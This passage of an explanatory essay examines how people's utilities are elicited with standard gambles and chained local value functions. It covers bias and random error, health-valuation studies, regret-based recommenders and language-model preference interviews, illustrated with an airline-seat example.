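| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.77 and 0.77 | | |
| 20 years | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 30 years | 0.98 | | 0.99 and 0.99 | |

Replacing only the better prize made no significant difference, but replacing the worse one did in three of four comparisons, including the one where both prizes were replaced. That comparison is the closest to a local gamble over seats, which usually has neither the best nor the worst flight as a prize.

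Loss aversion predicts roughly this pattern. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, the direct medians imply a chained value of 0.93 for 20 years when ten years replaces death, and 0.76 for ten years when 20 years replaces 40. The observed medians were 0.96 and 0.77.

Oliver then recalculated the values with five corrections. Only the correction for loss aversion without probability weighting improved consistency, reducing the number of significant differences from three to one in seven comparisons. The improvement is modest evidence, because a test with 30 people can easily miss real differences. After the correction, the three medians for ten years were all 0.57, but the median for 20 years was still 0.79 when measured directly and 0.88 when ten years replaced death in the gamble.

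Chaining also doesn't always make gambles more sensitive to minor illness. Lalonde, Clarke and colleagues compared 39 healthy people with 35 on diets for abnormal blood fats and 30 with angina. Neither direct nor chained gambles showed a difference between the groups, because nearly all the answers were at or close to the maximum. The time trade-off and a simple rating scale did show a difference.

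### Random error and where it spreads

Even an unbiased person won't give exactly the same answer twice. Lenert, Sherbourne and Reyna (2001) point out in *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview* that a simpler question is still useful for studying populations if it only makes answers more variable, but may not be if it also shifts the average answer. Software that advises one traveller can tolerate less random error, because it can't average over many people.

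A chained value combines three errors, so we might expect it to be much less precise than a direct one. But the scaling formula shrinks each error. Let b and w be the utilities of the better and worse prizes and v the local value. If the three answers have independent errors with the same standard deviation s, the chained value has a standard deviation of about

s × √[v² + (1 − v)² + (b − w)²].

For the overnight aisle seat, v is 0.5 and b − w is 10/23. With s = 0.1, the chained value has a standard deviation of 0.083, slightly less than the 0.1 for a direct gamble. This advantage disappears for values close to that of either prize.

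The larger problem is that all the values on a local scale share the errors in its anchors. Suppose the traveller's local answers are correct but she places the overnight window seat at 0.58 instead of 0.48. The value of her window seat rises by 2.3 points, the aisle seat's rises by 1.15 and the middle seat's stays the same. The three seats remain in the right order, so further local questions can't reveal the mistake. But the overnight window seat appears to be worth 13.3 points instead of 11, which places it above a daytime middle seat with the bag under the seat in front, worth 13.

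*Patients' Utilities for Cancer Treatments*, by Jansen, Stiggelbout and colleagues, shows how uncertain an anchor's value can be. They interviewed 70 women with early-stage breast cancer and valued radiotherapy and chemotherapy using six months in hospital after a serious accident as the anchor (the worse prize). Among 35 of the patients, the average value of the hospital stay was 0.35 with gambles and 0.08 with time trade-offs. A treatment 0.9 of the way from this anchor to good health would be worth 0.94 using the first value and 0.91 using the second. A treatment 0.4 of the way would be worth 0.61 or 0.45.

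Jansen and colleagues also found that 24 patients preferred the hospital stay to chemotherapy in the time trade-off, so the hospital stay could not serve as their anchor. The 2001 procedure for local value functions avoids this problem by taking the anchors from each person's own ranking.

Random errors don't always cancel, even if someone answers many times. Hershey and Schoemaker showed that they can turn into systematic bias as they pass from one answer to the next. The limits of the scale can also bias answers. The overnight middle seat is worth 0.04, so an upward error of 0.1 gives 0.14, but a downward error of 0.1 is cut off at 0. If the two errors are equally likely, the average answer is 0.07. The values of all the overnight seats below the window would then also be too high on average.

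### Shorter questions and longer chains

Local gambles may still be worthwhile if people answer them more accurately. In the flight example, the traveller must think about three attributes in both direct and local gambles. A rental-car customer might have to consider 26 attributes in a direct gamble but only four or five in a local one.

A more accurate local answer has a limited effect, though, because the two anchor questions still involve whole outcomes. If the traveller made no error in her local answer, the standard deviation of the chained value would fall only from 0.083 to 0.071. The chained method mainly saves effort. For a factor with 16 combinations, valuing every combination directly takes up to 16 gambles over whole outcomes, whereas the chained method takes at most two such gambles for the anchors and 14 short ones. A customer who would give up after five long questions might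 finish the chained interview.

Bias can outweigh this gain. For the traveller who weights probabilities, the chained value is too high by 0.13 and the direct one too low by 0.06. With random errors of 0.1 in each answer, the typical total error (root mean square) is 0.16 for the chained value and 0.12 for the direct one. The chained value would be more accurate only if the direct gamble were considerably noisier.

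### Repeated questions, checks and ranges

Repeating a question reduces random error but not bias. If this traveller answers every question four times and the interviewer averages the answers, the typical error falls from 0.12 to 0.08 for the direct value, but only from 0.16 to 0.14 for the chained value.

A consistency check can detect some of the remaining bias with a single extra question. Once the interviewer has placed both anchors, a direct gamble for the aisle seat predicts what the local answer should be:

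(direct value − worse anchor) / (better anchor − worse anchor).

For the traveller who weights probabilities, this gives 0.32, but her local answer was 0.65. The interviewer can show her the conflict and ask her to reconsider, but the check doesn't reveal which answer is wrong.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. The loss-averse traveller's two values, 0.44 and 0.49, are both about 0.2 too high, but most interviewers would probably accept them as close enough to each other. A check detects more errors if its questions are prone to different ones. Adding a comparison of two lotteries would help in her case, because neither option is a sure flight that she could treat as already hers.

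When someone is unsure, a range represents their answer more accurately than an exact number. *A Measurement Error Approach for Modeling Consumer Risk Preference* (1985) goes further and uses the errors in the elicited answers to derive the probability that a consumer will choose each option. But a range around a biased answer can exclude the correct value. In Bleichrodt's experiment, the gap between direct and chained values remained no matter which point in the students' ranges he used.

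Suppose the interviewer allows a margin of 0.05 on either side of each answer from the traveller who weights probabilities. Her local value is then between 0.60 and 0.70, her upper anchor between 0.56 and 0.66, and her lower anchor between 0 and 0.06. Combining the lowest and the highest values gives a range of about 0.33 to 0.48 for the aisle seat, which doesn't include 0.26. Software that minimizes regret would treat the value as certain to lie in this range. When the two methods disagree, it would be safer to widen the range to include the direct answer, here 0.20, and to ask more questions only if the recommendation depends on where in the wider range the value lies.

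## How well people without training can answer

Boutilier co-wrote the 2001 paper that described local gambles as relatively unproblematic, but in 2008 he and Braziunas called standard gambles "difficult for a user to answer accurately". They preferred comparisons and yes-or-no questions about bounds, which don't require the user to name a probability.

### A trial with people looking for flats

In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tried their questions on 40 users of UTPREF, which helps students find rental accommodation. The system keeps an incomplete GAI model of each user's preferences and recommends flats by minimax regret. They wanted to know whether it found the best or nearly the best flats, and whether users understood and accepted minimax regret. They also wanted to know whether questions that are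 valid for a GAI model give more accurate results than simpler "all else equal" questions.

*Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009) summarized the study while it was under review. Users found minimax regret reasonably intuitive. They made near-optimal choices with much less time and effort than searching even a small database took, and were very satisfied with the process. They accepted some types of question more readily than others. Boutilier also concluded that additive models are not realistic, but that the machinery needed to elicit GAI models soundly is "overkill".

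If he is right, much of the care needed in theory to choose conditioning sets makes little practical difference, at least for flats. That would help justify the 2001 procedure, which leaves some of those attributes out of its questions. But software that combines many answers can recommend a suitable flat even if several local values are wrong, so the trial supports the system as a whole more than any one kind of question.

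### Gambles about health

Health researchers have tested the gambles more thoroughly. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* (Kharroubi, Beyh and colleagues, 2020) used a procedure much like the one from 2001. At the American University of Beirut, 126 people each ranked eight health states, then valued seven of them with gambles between full health and the worst state. One more gamble placed the worst state between death and full health, which let the researchers convert the other answers to the full scale.

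Everyone finished, although two people gave all eight states the same value. A quarter found the task difficult and about a fifth felt bored or irritated. The interviews lasted 27 minutes on average, and the longest took 70.

Each gamble in the Beirut interviews took less than about 3.4 minutes, because the 27 minutes covered eight gambles, the ranking and a questionnaire. The traveller's two gambles would be quick. But a network of ten attributes with three values each can need 76 gambles if attributes have up to two parents. These would take more than four hours at 3.4 minutes each, and over an hour even at one minute each.

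Almost nine in ten of these respondents had a university degree, compared with about one in seven Lebanese adults. In the British study that used the same measure of health, the researchers had to exclude 36.8% of respondents from the analysis. Kharroubi and colleagues attributed their better result to the educated sample and to two well-trained interviewers, who made sure that everyone valued every state.

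Most adolescents can complete the task too. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, 97% of 144 participants completed the standard gamble, compared with 76% for the time trade-off. Three quarters called the gamble very easy, though 16% needed help, often from a parent or friend. The high completion rate shows that participants were willing to answer, but some may not have understood the task.

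Checks for impossible answers come closer to testing that. In *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, 150 melanoma patients filled in a paper form without an interviewer. They wrote the highest risk of sudden death they would accept to avoid each of six treatment or illness scenarios. Only 1% of the answers were missing, but 17 patients (11.3%) put scenarios in an impossible order, for example by rating blindness in both eyes as better than blindness in one. In an earlier study that presented the same scenarios in face-to-face computerized interviews, 11.2% of patients made such mistakes, so interviewers don't seem to have prevented them.

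The average utilities in the two studies differed by at most 0.02, while the medians differed by up to 0.21. For the two scenarios that ended in death from melanoma, the median on the paper form was exactly 0.50. Perhaps many patients wrote 50 because they were unsure, as people tend to do. Only 68% of the paper group thought their answers showed their feelings well, compared with 97% of those interviewed, although some of those interviewed may have said so to be polite. A paper form may therefore be good enough for estimating a population average but still be a poor guide to one person's preferences. Another team had given up on a mailed form that lowered the probability step by step, because many patients clearly struggled to understand it.

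### How much the same person's answers vary

Kharroubi and colleagues interviewed 21 of their participants again a few weeks later. On average, the values hardly changed. The intraclass correlation was 0.667, so about two thirds of the variation in the answers was stable between interviews. This is slightly below 0.7, the usual standard for comparing groups, and advising one person requires more precision.

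We can use the published test statistic to calculate how much individual answers changed between the two interviews. The average change was 0.0092 and the t-value was 0.549, so the standard error was 0.0092/0.549 = 0.0168. With 168 pairs of answers, the standard deviation of the changes was 0.0168 × √168, or about 0.22. If both interviews were equally noisy, the random error in a single answer had a standard deviation of 0.22/√2, or about 0.15. That is equivalent to 1.5 points on the traveller's overnight seat scale, which spans 10 points.

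Yes-or-no questions don't remove this error. Suppose the traveller's correct value for the aisle seat is 0.5, and that each time she answers, her indifference point varies around it in a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The chance that she picks the wrong option then depends on the probability in the question:

| Chance of the window in the question | Chance of a wrong answer |
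|---|---|
| 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 80% | 2% |

Her answers to bound questions are therefore reliable when the bound is far from her indifference point, which is also when the questions feel easy. A bisection search moves towards that point, where her answers become nearly random, but the regret-based software treats every answer as certain. Braziunas and Boutilier's change from exact probabilities to bounds makes sense if the software stops early, since a few rough bounds are often enough for a recommendation.

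All 21 people ranked the same state first in both interviews, but six changed which state they ranked last. One state was the worst on all six dimensions of health, so each of these people gave an illogical ranking at least once. The 2001 procedure uses the lowest-ranked outcome as the worse prize in every gamble, so a mistake there shifts all the other values. A traveller ranking three seats is less likely to make this mistake than someone ranking eight descriptions of illness, but it could easily happen with a merged attribute that has sixteen values.

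### Numeracy

People need to understand percentages to answer a standard gamble reliably. Less numerate people are less likely to give the lowest utility to the disease they fear most. Poor numeracy also affects time trade-offs, which don't involve probabilities. *Valuing health states* found logical inconsistencies in the time trade-offs of 60% of people who did badly on a short numeracy test, compared with 40% of those who did better.

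The same study compared the time trade-off with MACBETH, a method in which people describe the difference between two options in words such as "weak" or "strong" and a computer turns the words into numbers. Of 210 respondents, 48% preferred MACBETH, 22% preferred the time trade-off and the rest had no preference. Some liked MACBETH because they could compare states side by side, but others thought words left more room for interpretation.

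The traveller could use such words to describe how much her liking for the aisle seat differs from her liking for the window and middle seats. Her answers would measure strength of preference without involving risk, so they would give the same local value as a gamble only if she had no particular attitude to risk. Software could use them to rank options whose outcomes are certain or to choose a starting point for a gamble.

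A few questions can help identify in advance who is likely to struggle. *Validation of the Subjective Numeracy Scale* reports that people's ratings of their own ability with numbers predicted almost as well as a mathematics test whether they would complete a time trade-off effectively. A booking site could ask such questions and offer gambles only to customers who are comfortable with percentages. The others could rank the seats, and the site could assign evenly spaced values in that order.

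### From illness to seats and flats

Some of the difficulties in health studies come from the subject. In the melanoma study, 22% of the patients found the questions upsetting, perhaps partly because they had to consider sudden death. Respondents must also imagine illnesses they have never had. By contrast, most travellers have sat in all three kinds of seat, and the worst prize is a bad night. We can expect fewer refusals and probably less random error when people know the options well.

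But people who agree to a health interview have set aside the time, and many of them have an interviewer to keep them going. A customer on a booking site can leave at any moment and has little reason to think hard about a seat. People choosing a flat are somewhere in between. The choice matters enough to justify half an hour of questions, but they rent rarely and may never have lived with a long commute or a noisy street.

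The findings about numeracy probably carry over best, because gambles use the same percentages whatever the prizes are. The figure of 0.15 for random error is only a rough guide for seats, but using it is more realistic than assuming no error until someone asks the same people a set of gambles about seats or flats twice.

### Imagining that all else is equal

A local gamble also requires people to keep the other attributes fixed in their minds, and there are signs that they add to what the interviewer tells them. The main result of *Parents of healthy children assign lower quality of life measure to scenarios* was that parents gave lower values to otherwise identical descriptions of a child's health when the researchers labelled the illness as cancer. The parents must have brought in their own beliefs about cancer, although they were supposed to value only what was on the page.

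If an interviewer asks someone looking for a flat to compare two that are identical except that the rent for one is €300 lower, she may suspect that something is wrong with the cheaper one. Her answer then includes a penalty for suspected damp or noisy neighbours. If the model has separate attributes for these, the software counts the penalty twice.

The traveller can make a similar mistake with her bag. Even if the interviewer tells her that the bag is under the seat in front on every flight, she may picture it in the overhead locker when she imagines the aisle seat, because she prefers it there. She then answers 0.8 instead of 0.5, because she is judging a different flight from the one the interviewer described.

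People may also ignore what they are supposed to hold fixed. Half of the participants in Beirut said they had considered at most two of the six dimensions of health in their gambles. Mild and moderate pain made no detectable difference to their values, which suggests that they weren't paying attention to pain, although the small sample or cultural differences might also explain it. People would probably do worse on a local question that involves nine attributes.

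This may be why sound GAI questions seemed needlessly elaborate in the trial with flats. If the children of an attribute change the correct answer by only 0.03, as in Gonzales and Perny's example, random error of 0.15 hides the difference, and a longer question may add more confusion than it removes. The traveller's bag matters much more, since the correct answer is 0.5 if the bag is under the seat in front whichever seat she gets, and 0.9 if it is always overhead. It would be sensible to mention a fixed attribute only when it is likely to matter this much, and to show it in a picture of the flight rather than in a list.

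### Preferences that take shape during the questions

We have assumed that the traveller has a local value for the aisle before anyone asks about it, which many psychologists doubt. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while they answer. Simon and colleagues found that, as people made a decision, they came to like the chosen option's attributes more and the rejected option's attributes less. Fischer and colleagues found that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another.

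Both effects could mislead software. Suppose it asks the traveller to choose between a middle seat by day and a window seat overnight. She picks the daytime flight, and choosing it makes her think better of daytime flights. Her next few answers agree with the first, and the software treats them as further evidence of her preference, although its own question partly caused them. If flight time is the attribute she cares about most, it will also count for more in this choice than in a question about how many extra euros would make the two flights equal. A procedure that mixes the two formats therefore combines answers based on different sets of weights.

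The repeat interviews in Beirut suggest that people don't simply make up their answers on the spot. But the correlation of 0.667 probably overstates how stable their finer preferences are, because some states were much worse than others and almost anyone would rate them lower both times. A traveller who has flown for years presumably has firmer views on aisle seats than a first-time tenant has on commuting.

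In his 2009 slides, Boutilier listed as a drawback of comparisons and standard gambles that they leave people no room to explore or construct their preferences. He was also concerned that people must answer in terms of the catalogue's attributes, which may not be what they care about. A car buyer may care about safety, which one person defines by airbags and crash tests and another by brakes and tyres. A traveller may care mostly about whether she will sleep, and value a window seat only because she can lean against the wall.

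Boutilier proposed letting the user name a feature, such as being a "safe car", and then learning what she means by it from questions like "Do you consider this to be a safe car?" The software needs only enough of the definition to make a good recommendation, so it can stop asking about the definition if no safe car could be her best choice. In simulations, it chose at each step between a question about the definition and one about her preferences, depending on which it expected to help more. Boutilier considered it wasteful to finish one kind before starting the other, which is also an argument against collecting all the local values first.

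### Making the questions easier to answer

Pommeranz and colleagues also ran three studies of interfaces. In the first, people entered their holiday preferences by rating, sorting or giving emotional reactions to whole holidays and single attributes, such as a beach. They liked methods that took little mental effort, but when a method let them express more, effort no longer predicted how much they liked it. In the second study, people preferred to add detail through emotional reactions rather than a finer rating scale, and their willingness to do so depended on how familiar they were with the item and what they thought of it. In the third, people found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affected the desirability of the outcomes.

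Gambles take effort but let people express something that a ranking can't, and these results don't rule them out. The results suggest showing the traveller what her answer changes. If she moves a slider from 60% to 70% and sees the overnight flight with an aisle seat move above another flight in the list, she may realise that she didn't mean 70%. The risk is that she will then adjust the slider until her favourite flight comes first.

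Pommeranz and colleagues cite a study by Aloysius and colleagues in which people were less willing to accept a decision aid that forced them to make explicit trade-offs. They felt more conflict and thought its results were less accurate, but their decisions weren't necessarily worse. Ranking seats on one flight involves no such trade-off, but a gamble does, because a chance of the window seat comes with a risk of the middle seat.

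In another approach, example critiquing, the software shows an actual option and the user responds with a change, such as "similar, but cheaper". A traveller who sees an overnight flight with a middle seat and asks for the same flight with a window seat has made a local comparison. She didn't need to imagine any reference values, because everything she had to hold fixed was on the screen. This seems the most natural way to collect the rankings. It doesn't provide the numbers between 0 and 1, though the same screen could serve as the background for a bound question.

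### Borrowing from earlier respondents

Software can ask a person fewer questions if it has data on how other people answered. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) starts from a database of complete utility functions and groups similar ones together. It then looks for a small number of simple questions that can assign a new person to a group, and uses the group's utilities for that person. The method gave promising results on a small database about prenatal diagnosis.

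Suppose an airline has found two groups of overnight travellers. One group values the aisle at about 0.3 because they want to sleep undisturbed, and the other values it at about 0.8 because they often get up. Instead of using a gamble, the airline could ask a new customer whether undisturbed sleep or getting up easily matters more to her. But our traveller's value is 0.5, so assigning her to either group would give an error of 0.2 or 0.3, which is more than the typical random error in a gamble.

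It is safer to combine the group's answers with her own. If earlier travellers have an average value m with a standard deviation τ, and her own answer p has a random error with standard deviation s, the best estimate under bell-shaped curves is

(m/τ² + p/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²).

Suppose m = 0.6, p = 0.4 and s = 0.15. If earlier travellers mostly agreed with each other (τ = 0.1), the estimate is 0.54 with a typical error of 0.08. Without the database, she would have to answer the gamble about three times to get an error that small. If earlier travellers disagreed widely (τ = 0.3), the estimate is 0.44 with a typical error of 0.13, which is close to s, so the database hardly helps.

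People can agree on some items and not on others. In Beirut, the values of the mildest state all lay between 0.82 and 0.96, while those of one severe state ranged from 0.19 to 0.94. Borrowing from earlier answers also copies any bias in them. If loss aversion raised everyone's values in the database, the combined estimate will also be too high, and its small random error will make it look trustworthy.

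Ratings from earlier users can replace the database of utilities. *Choice based preference elicitation for collaborative filtering recommender systems* (2014) describes a method that finds the main dimensions along which those ratings differ. For each dimension, the software shows a new user a set of items from each end, and the user picks the set they prefer. After a few choices, the software can place the user among the earlier users and recommend nearby items. These questions are very easy to answer, but the dimensions needn't correspond to attributes, so the method doesn't produce local value functions.

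### Interviews by language models

Language models can now conduct the interview in ordinary conversation. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) combines such an interview with comparisons between homes. The user first tells the model what they are looking for, and the model records limits, such as a maximum rent, and ranks the features by importance. The software then draws a rough starting weight for each feature at random from a bell curve centred on zero, using a wider curve for features ranked higher. Finally, the user makes 25 comparisons between pairs of homes.

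To learn from these, the software assumes that the user chooses home x over home x′ with probability

Φ((u(x) − u(x′))/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and σ measures how inconsistent the choices are. The larger the difference in utility, the more reliably the user picks the better home. This produces numerical utilities without any gamble, but they reflect how consistently someone chooses and not how they feel about risk. They are suited to ranking homes, and there is no guarantee that they would give the right answer for a lottery.

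Eichelbeck and colleagues used about 95,000 listings from Madrid with 12 features each. In some versions, a neural network first compressed the 12 features into six numbers, so that the software had less to learn. The researchers then checked how many pairs from a set of 50 homes the software put in the right order:

| Method | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Original features, fixed starting weights | 0.539 |
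| Compressed features, fixed starting weights | 0.605 |
| Compressed features, weights drawn from the language model's ranking | 0.613 |
| Compressed features, exact weights from the language model | 0.488 |

Random guessing would get about half of the pairs right, so even the best version learned only a modest amount from 25 comparisons. Most of the improvement came with the compressed features. The interview's advantage over fixed weights, 0.008, is well within the margin of error of 0.024. Eichelbeck and colleagues suspect that the fixed weights did so well because they suited most of the simulated users, for example by favouring low rents, and that this wouldn't hold in a larger population.

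The last row is the most relevant to local value functions. The language model's ranking of the features was useful, but the exact weights it derived from a conversation were no better than guessing. People also seem to get an order right more easily than a number. Software that treats a doubtful number as exact can do worse than software that starts with a vague estimate.

The users in this study were also language models, which played four types of tenant, such as a student with a small budget. *UserBench* (2025) likewise used simulated travellers, who began with vague requests and revealed their preferences gradually and often indirectly. Models from mid-2025 had trouble working out what these travellers wanted. Their scores fell by more than 40% on average when they could select only one option for each aspect of the trip. Models have become much more capable since then, so these scores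 are probably out of date.

In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) adapt a model's responses to a user while the model is in use, and try to ask few questions. They object that earlier methods needed either many questions or a written description of what the user wants.

None of these three projects used standard gambles. A language model might be more useful for gambles than for guessing weights, because it could do some of what the trained interviewers did in Beirut. It could explain the lottery in different words, remind the traveller where her bag is, and ask again when an answer contradicts her ranking. Experiments with people, which Eichelbeck and colleagues list among their next steps, could test whether this would reduce the errors.
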